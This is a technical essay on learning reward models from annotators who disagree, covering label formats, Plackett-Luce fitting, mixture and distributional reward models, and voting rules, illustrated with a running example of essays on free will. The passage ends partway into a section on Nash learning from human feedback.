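*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) gives a short proof that one pairwise label per person can't reveal hidden types of annotator. Suppose each person scores a response by a weighted sum of its features, as a linear reward model does, and half the population has exactly the opposite weights to the other half. If one half is 80 percent likely to choose a response, the other half is 20 percent likely to choose it, so every comparison comes out 50 to 50 overall, whether the weights are large or small.

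Choices among three responses can show how deeply a population is divided when pairwise choices cannot. Suppose half the annotators give L a reward of 2, C a reward of 0 and N a reward of −2, and the other half give L −2, C 0 and N 2. In a choice among all three, L and N each get 44 percent and C gets 12 percent. If the rewards are instead 1, 0 and −1 for one half and −1, 0 and 1 for the other, L and N each get 38 percent and C gets 24 percent. If every annotator is indifferent, each response gets a third. In all three cases, every pairwise comparison splits 50 to 50.

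A theorem from econometrics generalises this. With enough people, one choice from each person among three or more options identifies the whole distribution of weights. The theorem assumes that the responses vary enough in every feature, that people's tastes are unrelated to which responses they see, that the features are known, and that scores are weighted sums of those features. Chidambaram and colleagues add that many varied pairs from each person would also work, but the number of pairs has to grow with the number of features, which is very large in a realistic reward model.

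They tested the idea on simulated people with three personalities. The first two were exact opposites, each making up 30 percent of the population, and the third was unrelated to both. Each simulated person chose once from two or three phrases, such as "act wild and crazy", according to how well the phrases fitted their personality. The researchers then used a method that sorts people into hidden types and trains a separate language model for each type. These were the accuracies in predicting each personality's preferences:

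| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden types, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Hidden types, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| One model for everyone (ordinary DPO) | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| Types known in advance | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way labels improved accuracy for the opposed personalities but slightly reduced it for the third, for which a single model for everyone worked better than training with either kind of label. Average accuracy, weighted by group size, rose from 58.0 percent with two-way choices to 60.4 percent with three-way choices. This gain is small for a population designed to make pairwise comparisons fail, and it leaves most of the gap in accuracy between these models and those given the personality types. Some of the gain may also come simply from the additional information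 in a choice among three options rather than two.

### Two answers from the same person

Developers can easily remedy the failure of pairs by recording who gave each answer. Suppose every annotator compares L with both C and N. In the original group, 40 annotators choose L both times, so L is the first choice of 40 annotators. In the alternative group, it is the first choice of only 25. If different annotators had answered the two questions, the developer would have seen L win 40 percent of the comparisons with C and 65 percent of those with N in both groups.

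Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, prove a general version of this. Like Chidambaram and colleagues, they assume that people value responses by weighting features. They show that:

- One comparison per person identifies the average weights, which is enough to find the response with the highest average value.
- One comparison per person can't identify how widely people's values are spread around that average.
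- Two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of weights.
- One graded comparison per person, which records only whether the preference is strong, also identifies the entire distribution.

A developer who wants to avoid responses that some people love and others hate therefore needs one of the last two. Two linked comparisons are enough because they show how often particular answers occur together, and combining this information over many different pairs of questions determines everything else.

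The first result seems to conflict with Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof that anonymous comparisons can't always reveal which response has the higher average value, but the two rest on different assumptions. Ge and colleagues give everyone's weights the same overall size, so nobody can care more about everything than anyone else does. They also assume that the developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any desired combination of features. A dataset with three essays on free will has far too little variety for that.

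The result on graded comparisons also requires "strong" to mean the same to everyone, which is unlikely given how differently people use scales. Two linked comparisons look more dependable, and they add little work because most annotators label many pairs anyway. Ge and colleagues point out that alignment datasets typically don't keep annotators' identities, so developers lose the link between comparisons by discarding one column of the data. A random code for each annotator would preserve the link without storing names.

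### Choosing a label format

A developer who shows annotators three responses at once can ask them to pick the best one, rank all three, rate each one, or mark which are acceptable.

A best-of-three label is the simplest kind, but it doesn't record what annotators think of the responses they didn't choose, so it doesn't show C's strength as a compromise.

A full ranking shows both the first choice and the order of the rest. To train a reward model on rankings, developers can use the Plackett–Luce formula, which treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. If s is a response's strength, meaning exp(r) for a reward of r, then:

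P(a first, b second, c third) = s(a) / [s(a) + s(b) + s(c)] × s(b) / [s(b) + s(c)]

If responses a, b and c have strengths of 3, 2 and 1, the probability of ranking them in that order is 3/6 × 2/3, or one third. With two responses, there is only one choice to make, so the formula is the same as Bradley–Terry. For a best-of-three label, the developer uses only the first fraction.

The choice of label and formula has a large effect on the rewards. The table shows the best fits for the same 100 annotators, and how often a language model that starts out producing the three essays equally often would produce each one after training with β at 1:

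| Training data | Reward of L | Reward of C | Reward of N | Output (L, C, N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, Bradley–Terry | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0 | 34%, 45%, 21% |
| Best-of-three labels, Plackett–Luce | 0.47 | 0 | 0.34 | 40%, 25%, 35% |
| Full rankings, Plackett–Luce | 0.71 | 1.09 | 0 | 34%, 49%, 17% |

Full rankings include each annotator's first choice, but the Plackett–Luce model fitted to them predicts that 49 percent of annotators will rank C first, about twice the real figure. All 75 annotators who don't rank C first rank it second, and each second place raises the model's estimate of C's strength. In the alternative group, where C has more first choices, the model predicts slightly fewer (47 percent). A model with a single strength per response can't describe a response that many people rank second and few rank first. So collecting rankings only helps if the developer uses a model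 that can distinguish groups of annotators, or counts the first choices separately.

Ratings can record how much better one response is than another, and also a low opinion of all of them, but they are hard to give. In MIT News' *When it comes to predicting people’s preferences*, Constantinos Daskalakis, one of the researchers behind the best-of-three theorem, says that it is very hard to put a precise number such as 4.37 on the benefit of a single item, and much easier to compare two. Ge and colleagues likewise think that people find it easier to report a strong or weak preference than a numerical value. People also use scales differently. One compatibilist may rate C, L and N at 90, 60 and 50, and another with the same opinions may rate them at 70, 20 and 0. Subtracting each annotator's average makes such ratings more comparable, but it also removes any record that one annotator found all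 three responses tolerable.

Approval, in which annotators tick every response they find acceptable, is quick and doesn't force them to compare responses they reject. The results depend on what "acceptable" means. If annotators tick only the position they believe, L gets 40 ticks, N gets 35 and C gets 25. If they tick everything except their last choice, C gets 100, L gets 65 and N gets 35. The instructions should therefore define "acceptable". "Could this position be true?" and "Would this be a fair answer to give a user?" are both reasonable tests, but the same person may tick different responses under each. The first also lets an undecided annotator tick two contraries without being inconsistent.

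Less theory guides the use of approval ballots here. Ouaguenouni and colleagues leave them to future work, and the proofs about best-of-three labels don't cover them. Approval ballots can still supplement a ranking by showing where in it an annotator stops finding the responses acceptable, which the ranking alone doesn't show.

### Breaking rankings into pairs

Ouyang and colleagues split the rankings they collected for InstructGPT, their 2022 model, into pairs. If a developer does the same with the free-will rankings and doesn't record which pairs came from the same ranking, nobody can tell the original annotators from the alternative group any more.

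Splitting also makes the dataset look larger than it is, since the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses all come from one person's judgment. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, their reward model overfitted, meaning it memorised the training data instead of learning general patterns. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from each ranking in a single training step.

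*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports the same problem with ratings. The researchers asked scientists to rate five AI-generated hypotheses and converted the ratings into pairs. When they included pairs that followed logically from others, the model's accuracy was nearly 90 percent on the training data but below 60 percent on new data, so they left such pairs out.

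*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that, if people follow the Plackett–Luce model, training on whole rankings and training on rankings split into pairs both lead to the correct rewards. Splitting is still less efficient, because whole rankings give more precise estimates when there is a lot of data. The proof assumes that everyone shares one set of strengths, so it doesn't apply to a population with several camps.

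The practical advantage of the Plackett–Luce formula is also uncertain. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) compared the two methods on three simulated robot tasks in which an AI model ranked images of the robot's progress. Each did well in some settings, and neither was clearly better overall. The paper also cites earlier work in which splitting rankings was faster and produced better results than the Plackett–Luce formula.

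*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) gives a more basic reason to doubt some of the theoretical gains from larger sets. Its own proof treats a ranking of several copies of two items as a batch of independent comparisons between them, but the paper notes that a person who ranks A above B once is unlikely to decide independently about the next copy.

Best-of-three labels need particular care, because splitting them introduces a bias. A developer who records only that the chosen response beat the other two gets these pairs:

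| Pair | Labels for the first | Labels for the second | True preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| L against C | 40 | 25 | 40 to 60 |
| L against N | 40 | 35 | 65 to 35 |
| N against C | 35 | 25 | 35 to 65 |

C now appears to lose to both rivals, although it beats each of them in a direct comparison. The 35 supporters of N prefer C to L, but their labels don't record that preference, so they drop out of the comparison. The numbers and the resulting rewards are the same as when annotators could press "neither". This is fine if the reward should reflect first choices, but a developer who mixes these labels with ordinary pairwise ones, believing that both measure the same thing, makes a serious mistake.

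### Responses that cover the positions

In every format, the labels depend on which responses the annotators see. Suppose the developer shows them L, C and the survey S, but not N, the essay that denies free will. The 35 supporters of N now choose S, their second choice. From the labels, 35 percent of annotators appear to like surveys best, although nobody would choose S if N were available.

This could easily happen by accident, because developers usually generate the responses by sampling repeatedly from a language model. If 5 percent of the model's essays argue against free will, a set of four will include at least one such essay only 19 percent of the time.

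Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how serious the problem is for values in general. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between responses to everyday prompts. The responses were chosen to differ along two scales from research on global values, one from traditional to secular values and the other from survival (economic and physical security) to self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. The English responses of 21 language models almost all leaned towards secular and self-expression values, and fitted the preferences of only 41 percent of people.

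When the researchers sampled four responses in the usual way, the set contained at least one traditional response 15 percent of the time and at least one survival response 30 percent of the time. Making the sampling more random did not reliably increase these rates. They rose to 60 percent for traditional values and 53 percent for survival values when the researchers asked one model to write all four responses together and told it that the responses should "represent diverse values".

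Models also learned more from response sets with better coverage. The researchers trained language models to favour each of the four values, using an AI judge to label the responses. Training on ordinary samples made the models hardly more likely to express the intended value, even when the samples came from 21 different models. After training on the more varied sets, the models beat the originals in roughly 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. These figures show that variety matters for learning, but because the same AI judge chose the training labels and scored the results, they don't show that people would notice an equally large difference.

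The team used this approach to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators. Each annotator chose the best of four responses. For the first message in a conversation, three of the four came from the prompt for diverse values and one was a model's default answer. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, and the typical annotator took part in 26 conversations. The dataset therefore includes both several people's choices on the same prompt and many choices by the same person, which a developer needs to study disagreement.

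When the positions on a question are known, a developer can request a response for each one, which is better than asking for diversity. Even the varied sets lacked a traditional response 40 percent of the time. For free will, the developer can request one essay for each position, check that each is accurate and well argued, and add a survey. The check matters because a model may write a strong defence of the view it usually expresses and weak defences of the others. Annotators who prefer the stronger essay would then seem to prefer its position.

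Using one essay per position also avoids splitting a position's support between duplicates. If the set contains two equally good libertarian essays, the 40 libertarians may split evenly between them. N then leads with 35 first choices, followed by C with 25 and each libertarian essay with 20. A slightly worse duplicate does L no harm under best-of-four labels, because everyone who likes L still chooses it, whereas under pairwise labels such a duplicate raised L's reward.

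### How much work each label takes

Ouaguenouni and colleagues measure effort by the number of comparisons an annotator has to make. To find the best of several responses, the annotator can compare the first two, then compare the winner with the next, and so on. Ranking them all takes longer:

| Responses shown | Comparisons to find the best | Comparisons to rank all, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
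| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 8 | 19 |

For three responses, a full ranking takes at most one more comparison than a best-of-three label, and it also gives the order of the other two. With long essays, annotators may spend more effort reading than comparing. An annotator who ranks L, C and N reads three essays and provides a preference for all three pairs. If three different annotators each compare one pair, they do six readings in total, and the developer doesn't learn anyone's first choice among the three.

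Larger sets may also make annotators less consistent, but a comparison of two projects gives no sign that choosing from four texts produces much worse labels than choosing from two. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project whose annotators picked the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time. They agreed with the hired annotators 38 percent of the time on one task and 46 percent on another. Random guessing would give 25 percent. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed 73 percent of the time on pairs, where guessing gives 50 percent. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, the researchers' 60 percent is 0.47 and the contractors' 73 percent is 0.45. The comparison is rough because the tasks and people were different.

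The number of annotators can become a bigger constraint than the effort required of each one. By Ouaguenouni and colleagues' formula, about 960 annotators are enough to estimate the first-choice shares of three responses to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence. To get the same accuracy for every possible set of three from ten responses, a developer needs about 230,000 annotators if each judges one set, or about 1,900 if each ranks all ten, which takes up to 22 comparisons per person. These figures are cautious upper limits and assume that people answer truthfully and without error, but they are a strong reason to compare a few positions instead of many individual texts.

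With only 100 annotators, L's 40 percent share of first choices has a margin of error of about 10 points. Its lead over N, at 35 percent, could easily be due to which annotators took part.

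## Reward models that keep the positions apart

A model that gives each essay a single score badly overestimates how many annotators rank C first, even when it is trained on full rankings. A reward model has to output more than one number per response to distinguish libertarians, compatibilists and people who deny free will. It could give each response a spread of scores, a score for each hidden type of annotator, a set of votes, or a score for each named position.

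### A spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that the standard model ranks responses by Borda score, also proposed an alternative called distributional preference learning. In the simpler of its two versions, the reward model outputs a mean m and a variance v for each response. Together they describe a bell curve of the scores that different people might give it, and the model predicts choices as follows:

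P(A preferred to B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(v(A) + v(B)))

Like the logistic function, Φ (the cumulative normal distribution) turns any number into a probability. If A's mean is higher by 1, annotators choose A 84 percent of the time when both variances are 0.5, but only 69 percent when both are 2. In the other version, the model assigns a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. Both versions train on the same anonymous pairs as the standard model.

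The researchers first tried an artificial case in which the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number. Half the people valued an option above 0.8 at twice its number, and the other half valued it at zero. The model correctly assigned a wide spread of values to each option above 0.8.

The researchers then returned to Anthropic's mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The prompts tended to reveal which standard applied, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. They measured r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between responses rather than from the spread of scores for each response. With the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The ten-score version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. A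 developer can therefore treat a drop in r² as a warning of mixed standards, but only when comparing models of the same version.

Using the spread can also make a reward model more cautious. When Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the bottom 1 percent of its distribution instead of its mean, the ten-score model preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak prompt 13 percent of the time, down from 32 percent, and remained equally accurate at judging helpfulness. On free will, however, scoring this way would favour a response that nobody dislikes, which may be an evasive one.

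### What the spread leaves out

A wide spread suggests that people value a response differently, but it doesn't show how many positions they hold. Scores of −1 and 1 from two equal camps have the same mean and variance as scores of −1.22, 0 and 1.22 from three. Even if a model can show separate peaks, the number of peaks reflects levels of approval rather than positions. If annotators score an essay 1 when it defends their own view and 0 otherwise, L's scores have two peaks, and the lower one contains the scores of both the compatibilists and the people who deny free will.

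The spread can also make the wrong response look the most disputed. The bell-curve model can fit all three free-will results exactly, which Bradley–Terry can't. But every exact fit makes C's standard deviation more than three times L's and more than twice N's, although C is the only essay that nobody ranks last. This happens because C beats N by less than C's win over L and L's win over N would together suggest. The model treats people's scores for different essays as independent, so it can fit the shortfall only by making C's score vary more.

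The size of a spread also doesn't mean much by itself. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. They prove that two extra labels per response solve this problem. Each label records whether the response clears a fixed threshold, so together they sort responses into bad, normal and good.

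Suppose the thresholds are at −1 and 1. If 84 percent of annotators place an essay above the lower threshold and 16 percent place it above the higher one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69 and 31 percent, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. Fang and colleagues report better reward models on four datasets with this method, but they took the extra labels from other reward models and AI judges. For free will, a developer would do better to get these labels from the annotators, because an AI judge may have its own preferred position. Without such labels, a developer can check the spreads by training the model twice from different starting values. If the spreads change a lot between runs, they are weak evidence about the annotators.

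Real ratings often don't form a bell curve. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found that the individual helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 formed separate clusters, with a gap between them, for 28 percent of responses. Their reward model starts from random noise and refines it into a score, much as some image generators refine noise into a picture. Doing this 32 times gives a sample of scores that can have any number of peaks.

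The samples had several peaks for 63 percent of responses that people had given both low and high ratings, but also for 38 percent of responses whose ratings differed by at most one point. The peaks are therefore a poor test of whether a particular response is disputed. The design also works best with ratings. When the researchers had only preference pairs, they had to invent target scores a fixed distance apart, which contain no information about how far apart people's opinions are.

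### Hidden types of annotator

A mixture model assumes that annotators belong to a few types, each with its own rewards, but that nobody has recorded who belongs to which. The developer needs to know each annotator's type to fit the rewards, but also needs the rewards to identify the types. The usual solution, expectation–maximisation, starts with a guess and alternates between estimating the types and fitting the rewards.

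One model of the 100 annotators' rankings has two types of annotator, A and B, each with half the population. As a starting guess, type A gives L, C and N strengths of 3, 2 and 1, and type B gives them 1, 2 and 3.

The expectation step calculates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type. By the Plackett–Luce formula, a type A annotator ranks the essays L, C, N with probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3, and a type B annotator does so with probability 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15. The first probability is five times the second, so an annotator with this ranking belongs to type A with probability 5/6.

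The maximisation step refits the types, counting each annotator partly in both. The 40 libertarians count as 33.3 people in type A and 6.7 in type B. Adding up all three groups gives type A 58 percent of the population. The developer then finds the strengths that best fit each type's share of the rankings. Type A now puts N first only 4 percent of the time, and type B does so 49 percent of the time. With these new strengths, the developer repeats the expectation step, and so on:

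| Ranking | Annotators | Chance of type A, first round | Second round | Third round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, C, N | 40 | 83% | 93% | 99% |
| C, L, N | 25 | 75% | 88% | 98% |
| N, C, L | 35 | 17% | 5% | 1% |

The process settles with all 65 people who believe in free will in type A and the 35 who deny it in type B. Type A puts L first 62 percent of the time and C first 38 percent, and never puts N first. This reproduces all the rankings exactly, so a third type can't improve the fit, even though the dispute has three positions.

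The result also depends on the starting guess. If both types start with the same strengths, every annotator has an equal chance of belonging to either, so the two types receive identical updates and never separate. The developer is left with the single-score model and its wrong prediction that 49 percent will rank C first. In larger problems, guesses that are less obviously bad can also lead to a poor solution, so it helps to run the procedure from several starting points and compare the results. Types that change from run to run, or that have nearly identical rewards, are signs of failure.

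### MoPLEx

A current method of this kind comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MoPLEx*, who fit a mixture of Plackett–Luce models to language model responses. Every type starts from the same base language model with an equal share of the population, and trains its own small set of additional weights. (Randomness in these weights presumably keeps the types from staying identical.)

Pairs, and sometimes short rankings, contain too little information to identify the types. Li and colleagues show that if each ranking covers fewer than 2k responses, two different mixtures of k types can produce the same rankings. Three types would therefore need rankings of at least six responses. To avoid such long rankings, they have the base model write extra responses and place them, unranked, below the ones that annotators judged. They prove that with enough extra responses the mixture has only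 one solution. But the proof allows an extra response to appear anywhere in a ranking, whereas the method always puts it at the bottom.

This shortcut could introduce errors on a contested question. Suppose annotators ranked only L and C, and the base model adds an essay that denies free will. The method would record that all 100 annotators like the essay less than L and C, including the 35 who agree with it. When the researchers checked, over 81 percent of the added responses did score below the existing ones, but the scoring used general quality criteria such as helpfulness and honesty.

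The researchers tested the method on data with known types. UltraFeedback ranks four responses by each of four criteria, and they kept only cases where these rankings differed. Persona contains pairwise choices for 12 demographic profiles.

| | UltraFeedback | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the correct type, guessing | 25% | 8% |
| Assigned to the correct type, earlier mixtures trained on pairs | 27% | 18–20% |
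| Assigned to the correct type, MoPLEx | 71% | 57% |
| Pairs ordered correctly, best single model | 63% | 58% |
| Pairs ordered correctly, MoPLEx | 75% | 76% |

These are large improvements, though the language model was small (0.6 billion parameters) and the test sets contained only 452 and 258 rankings. On Persona, accuracy on pairs rose from 60 to 76 percent as the researchers lengthened the rankings from 12 to 26 responses. No annotator had judged the extra responses, so it isn't clear why they helped so much.

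Developers can choose the number of types by adding types until accuracy on new data stops improving. On Persona, accuracy was 65 percent with 4 types, 70 percent with 8, 76 percent with 12 and 77 percent with 16, so this rule would have found roughly the right number. In the free-will example, the rule would stop at two types.

MoPLEx assigns a type to each ranking. A developer who keeps an ID for each annotator can instead assign a type to each person, which is more reliable. In the first round above, a libertarian's ranking made type A five times as likely as type B. A second ranking by the same person on a similar prompt, with the same odds, would make type A 25 times as likely.

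### A set of reward functions that vote

Hidden types need not correspond to real groups of people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of reward functions to match how annotators split on each pair of responses, without trying to identify the real groups. Each function has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the total weight of the functions that give a response the higher reward equals the share of annotators who prefer it. If the average squared difference between that weight and that share is at most ε, the set is ε-calibrated.

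The main theorem is that 1/(4ε) reward functions, rounded up, are enough to keep the average squared error to at most ε, however many annotators there are. The proof uses the preferences of k randomly chosen annotators as the reward functions. If a share p of all annotators prefer a response, the share in the sample differs from p by an average squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). At least one sample must have an error no larger than the average. For a typical error of at most 10 percentage points, ε is 0.01, so 25 functions are enough.

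This proves that a good set exists but doesn't help find it, because nobody observes an annotator's complete preferences. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even for a single prompt. Halpern and colleagues therefore build the set one reward model at a time. They train the first on the share of annotators who preferred each response, train each later one on the remaining errors, and readjust all the weights after each addition.

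They trained sets of eight functions on four datasets with an average of 3.5 to 10 votes per pair. In the dataset with 10, the voters were other reward models. On new prompts, sets of two to four functions were often already better calibrated than any single function that casts one vote per pair could be, and the improvement levelled off at around six. A set can easily beat a single function when opinion is divided, because the single function must vote entirely for one response. On C against L, its squared error is therefore at least 0.16. The standard model's predicted probability for this pair, 56.9 percent, is much closer to the true 60 percent. But votes are a better measure than probabilities of what happens after training with a small β, when the chatbot nearly always produces the response with the higher reward.

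The method doesn't require a record of who gave each label, but it requires several labels per pair. With four annotators and a true split of 60 to 40, chance alone adds an average squared error of 0.06 to the measured result, six times the target of 0.01. A developer could therefore mistake a well-calibrated set for a poorly calibrated one.

Even perfect calibration can misrepresent first choices. Both of these sets match all three free-will results:

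| Ranking by the reward function | Weight in the first set | Weight in the second set |
|---|---|---|
| L, C, N | 40% | 5% |
| C, L, N | 25% | 60% |
| N, C, L | 35% | 0% |
| N, L, C | 0% | 35% |

Yet the functions that rank C first carry 25 percent of the weight in the first set and 60 percent in the second. If the developer trains a chatbot on each function and picks one at random by weight for each user, the chatbots from the second set would defend compatibilism more than twice as often as they should. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that matching choices among larger sets of answers would require rankings or labels that mark the best of several answers. They also caution that on highly contested issues a neutral answer, or even a refusal, may be safer than mirroring the population.

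Some reward functions in a set may represent extreme views. The researchers prove that a developer can remove functions that disagree with the population unusually often, though this makes calibration somewhat worse. Removing them needs care in a philosophical dispute. In the free-will example, a function that ranks the essays N, C, L disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator on 57 percent of pairs, compared with 37 percent for C, L, N. The N, C, L function is unpopular, but it represents 35 of the 100 annotators.

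### Scores for named positions

When the positions are known in advance, the developer can give each one its own score. For free will, the reward model could output three scores for how acceptable a response is to a libertarian, a compatibilist and someone who denies free will. For an ethical question, the scores could represent consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. People who know each position well would rate responses from that point of view, and the developer would train one output on each set of ratings.

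One version of the model built by Wang and colleagues outputs 19 scores for named attributes such as helpfulness and coherence. Each of its 569,000 training examples has ratings for only some of these attributes, and training ignores the missing ones, so not every response needs every rating. For standard tests, the researchers average the 19 scores into a single reward. On free will, averaging would undo the benefit of separate scores, because an essay that scores 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1 with the three camps has the same average as a bland overview that scores 0.5 with all of them. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) similarly warns that methods designed for diversity still fail if they reduce several acceptable answers to one target.

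Alternatively, the developer can ask annotators which position they hold and store each answer with that annotator's labels. The developer can then train a separate reward model for each group, or one model that takes the annotator's position as an additional input. The question should include "undecided" and "another view" as options, since some annotators won't hold any of the three main positions.

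Small groups are the main difficulty. With only 25 compatibilists, any percentage measured among them has a margin of error of up to 20 points. The developer would need to sample about 900 philosophers at random to find 100 who deny free will. If every member of a group gives the same ranking, as in the free-will example, fitting the Bradley–Terry model also pushes the gaps between rewards towards infinity, so the model needs a penalty on large rewards.

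Recorded positions don't fully explain annotators' choices. Halpern and colleagues note that people who match on every recorded trait, such as demographics and ideology, can still disagree sharply. An annotator's answer to a direct question about free will should predict their choices between essays on free will better than age or nationality does, but two people who deny free will may still disagree about whether C or L is the better essay. If the annotators within a group disagree with each other nearly as much as with everyone else, the developer has recorded the wrong thing.

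### When discovered types are about style

If a developer hasn't recorded positions, a mixture model won't necessarily find them, because it separates annotators by whatever best explains their labels. Length and detail were the most common causes of disagreement among real annotators, and they matter for nearly every prompt, whereas views on free will matter for very few. With two types and a general dataset, the model will probably separate people who like long answers from people who like short ones.

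An example from Halpern and colleagues suggests that separate reward functions can all favour neutral responses. They asked a language model whether the Bible is based on facts, and took the response that each of five reward functions scored highest out of 100. All five were cautious and neutral. One was a single short sentence and another emphasised spiritual guidance, but none argued that the Bible is true or that it is false. This may be partly because none of the 100 responses took a side.

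Li and colleagues could check whether their types were correct because they knew the criteria behind each ranking. A developer can run a similar check for free will by asking a few hundred annotators for their position and comparing the answers with the types. If every type contains the same mix of positions as the whole group, the types are unrelated to annotators' positions on free will. Using essays of equal length and similar tone makes this result less likely.

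Named scores and recorded positions avoid the problem but can represent only the positions the developer thought of. They also aren't available for most existing datasets. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that training separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness requires knowing which standard each label followed, which developers often don't know. A spread of scores or a mixture may then be the only option.

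A developer who knows the positions of some annotators can also combine the two approaches, using those annotators' labels to set the starting rewards for each type and then running expectation–maximisation on everyone's labels. If the types drift away from the recorded positions during training, something else, such as a preference for shorter essays, explains the labels better than the positions do.

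## Voting rules for combining annotators who disagree

A reward model can give each response a separate score for each position, but the developer still has to train the chatbot to answer in some particular way. Combining many preferences into one model requires a voting rule, even if the developer doesn't think of it as one.

### Five rules for the same 100 annotators

The running example shows how much depends on the rule:

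| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First choices | Pick the response that most annotators rank first | L |
| Borda | Pick the response with the most pairwise wins | C |
| Majority comparison | Pick the response that beats each rival head to head | C |
| Maximal lottery | Pick the distribution that no other distribution beats on average | C every time |
| Proportional sampling | Draw an annotator at random and give their favourite | L 40%, N 35%, C 25% |

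Borda and majority comparison agree here, but they can pick different winners. Suppose 60 annotators rank N, L, C and 40 rank L, C, N. N beats each rival 60 to 40, yet L has the higher Borda score, 140 to 120, because nobody ranks it last. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-person version of this example to show that standard training can settle on a response that loses to the majority's favourite.

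### When majorities form a cycle

Majority comparison sometimes picks no winner. Suppose three groups of annotators, equal in size, rank the responses A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever response the developer picks, two thirds of the annotators prefer one particular other response.

The Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same reward, because each wins two thirds of its comparisons against one rival and one third against the other. The rewards look as if everybody found the responses equally good, and training on them changes nothing.

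Majority preferences about free will could form a cycle. Someone who wants above all to hold on to free will might rank the essays L, C, N. A compatibilist who finds the libertarian account of choice mysterious might rank them C, N, L. Someone who thinks determinism rules out free will, and that compatibilism is a play on words, might rank them N, L, C. If these three groups are equal in size, two-thirds of the annotators prefer L to C, two-thirds prefer C to N, and two-thirds prefer N to L.

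The 100 annotators in the running example are also close to a cycle. If 16 of the 40 libertarians ranked compatibilism below denying free will, N would beat C 51 to 49, while C would still beat L and L would still beat N.

Liu and colleagues estimated how common cycles are by randomly dividing a population among the six possible rankings of three responses. With every division equally likely, about 6 percent produced a cycle. They also proved that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows, assuming at least three annotators who rank independently. The proof requires either that every ranking is equally likely or that annotators build their rankings by drawing responses one at a time in proportion to fixed strengths, none of them extremely large or small.

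Neither result measures how often real annotators produce cycles. Real opinions don't divide at random, and the near-certainty applies to a panel of fixed size that ranks an ever longer list. In a very large population with unequal strengths, the majority would favor the stronger item in each pair, so those cycles come from having few annotators. The 6 percent figure seems closer to the situation of a developer with one essay for each of three positions. A cycle can't occur there if nobody ranks one particular essay last, as with C among the original annotators.

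### Why a more detailed reward model doesn't help

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same 67 to 33 splits to show why a reward model can't handle a cycle, even if it represents the responses in finer detail.

Suppose the reward model describes each response by two yes-or-no features. A has only the first feature, B has only the second, and C has both. A model that uses only the first feature has to give A and C the same reward, although 67 percent of annotators prefer C to A. A model that uses both features can give all three different rewards, but it still can't match the labels, because it would have to score A 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A. With or without the second feature, the best model predicts 50 percent for every pair, and its average loss is 0.057 higher than that of a perfect prediction.

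Dong and colleagues prove that the excess loss of any such reward model is the sum of an embedding loss, which comes from treating different responses as the same, and an agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no single score can match. In the example, the second feature turns all of the embedding loss into agreement cost. The same decomposition holds for DPO.

In experiments with simulated preferences, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of features grew. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. The rise in the total beyond that point presumably comes from how the models were trained, because a model with more features could leave the extra ones unused, so its best possible fit can't be worse. Developers would benefit from checking for cycles among the positions before paying for a larger reward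 model.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem by dropping the single score. The developer trains a preference model that reads two responses together and predicts what share of annotators would prefer each. The developer then sets up a game between two language models. Each writes a response to the prompt, and a player's payoff is the share of annotators who prefer its response minus the share who prefer the other. For the free-will essays, the payoffs in percentage points are:

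| | Opponent answers L | Opponent answers C | Opponent answers N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer L | 0 | −20 | +30 |
| Answer C | +20 | 0 | +30 |
| Answer N | −30 | −30 | 0 |

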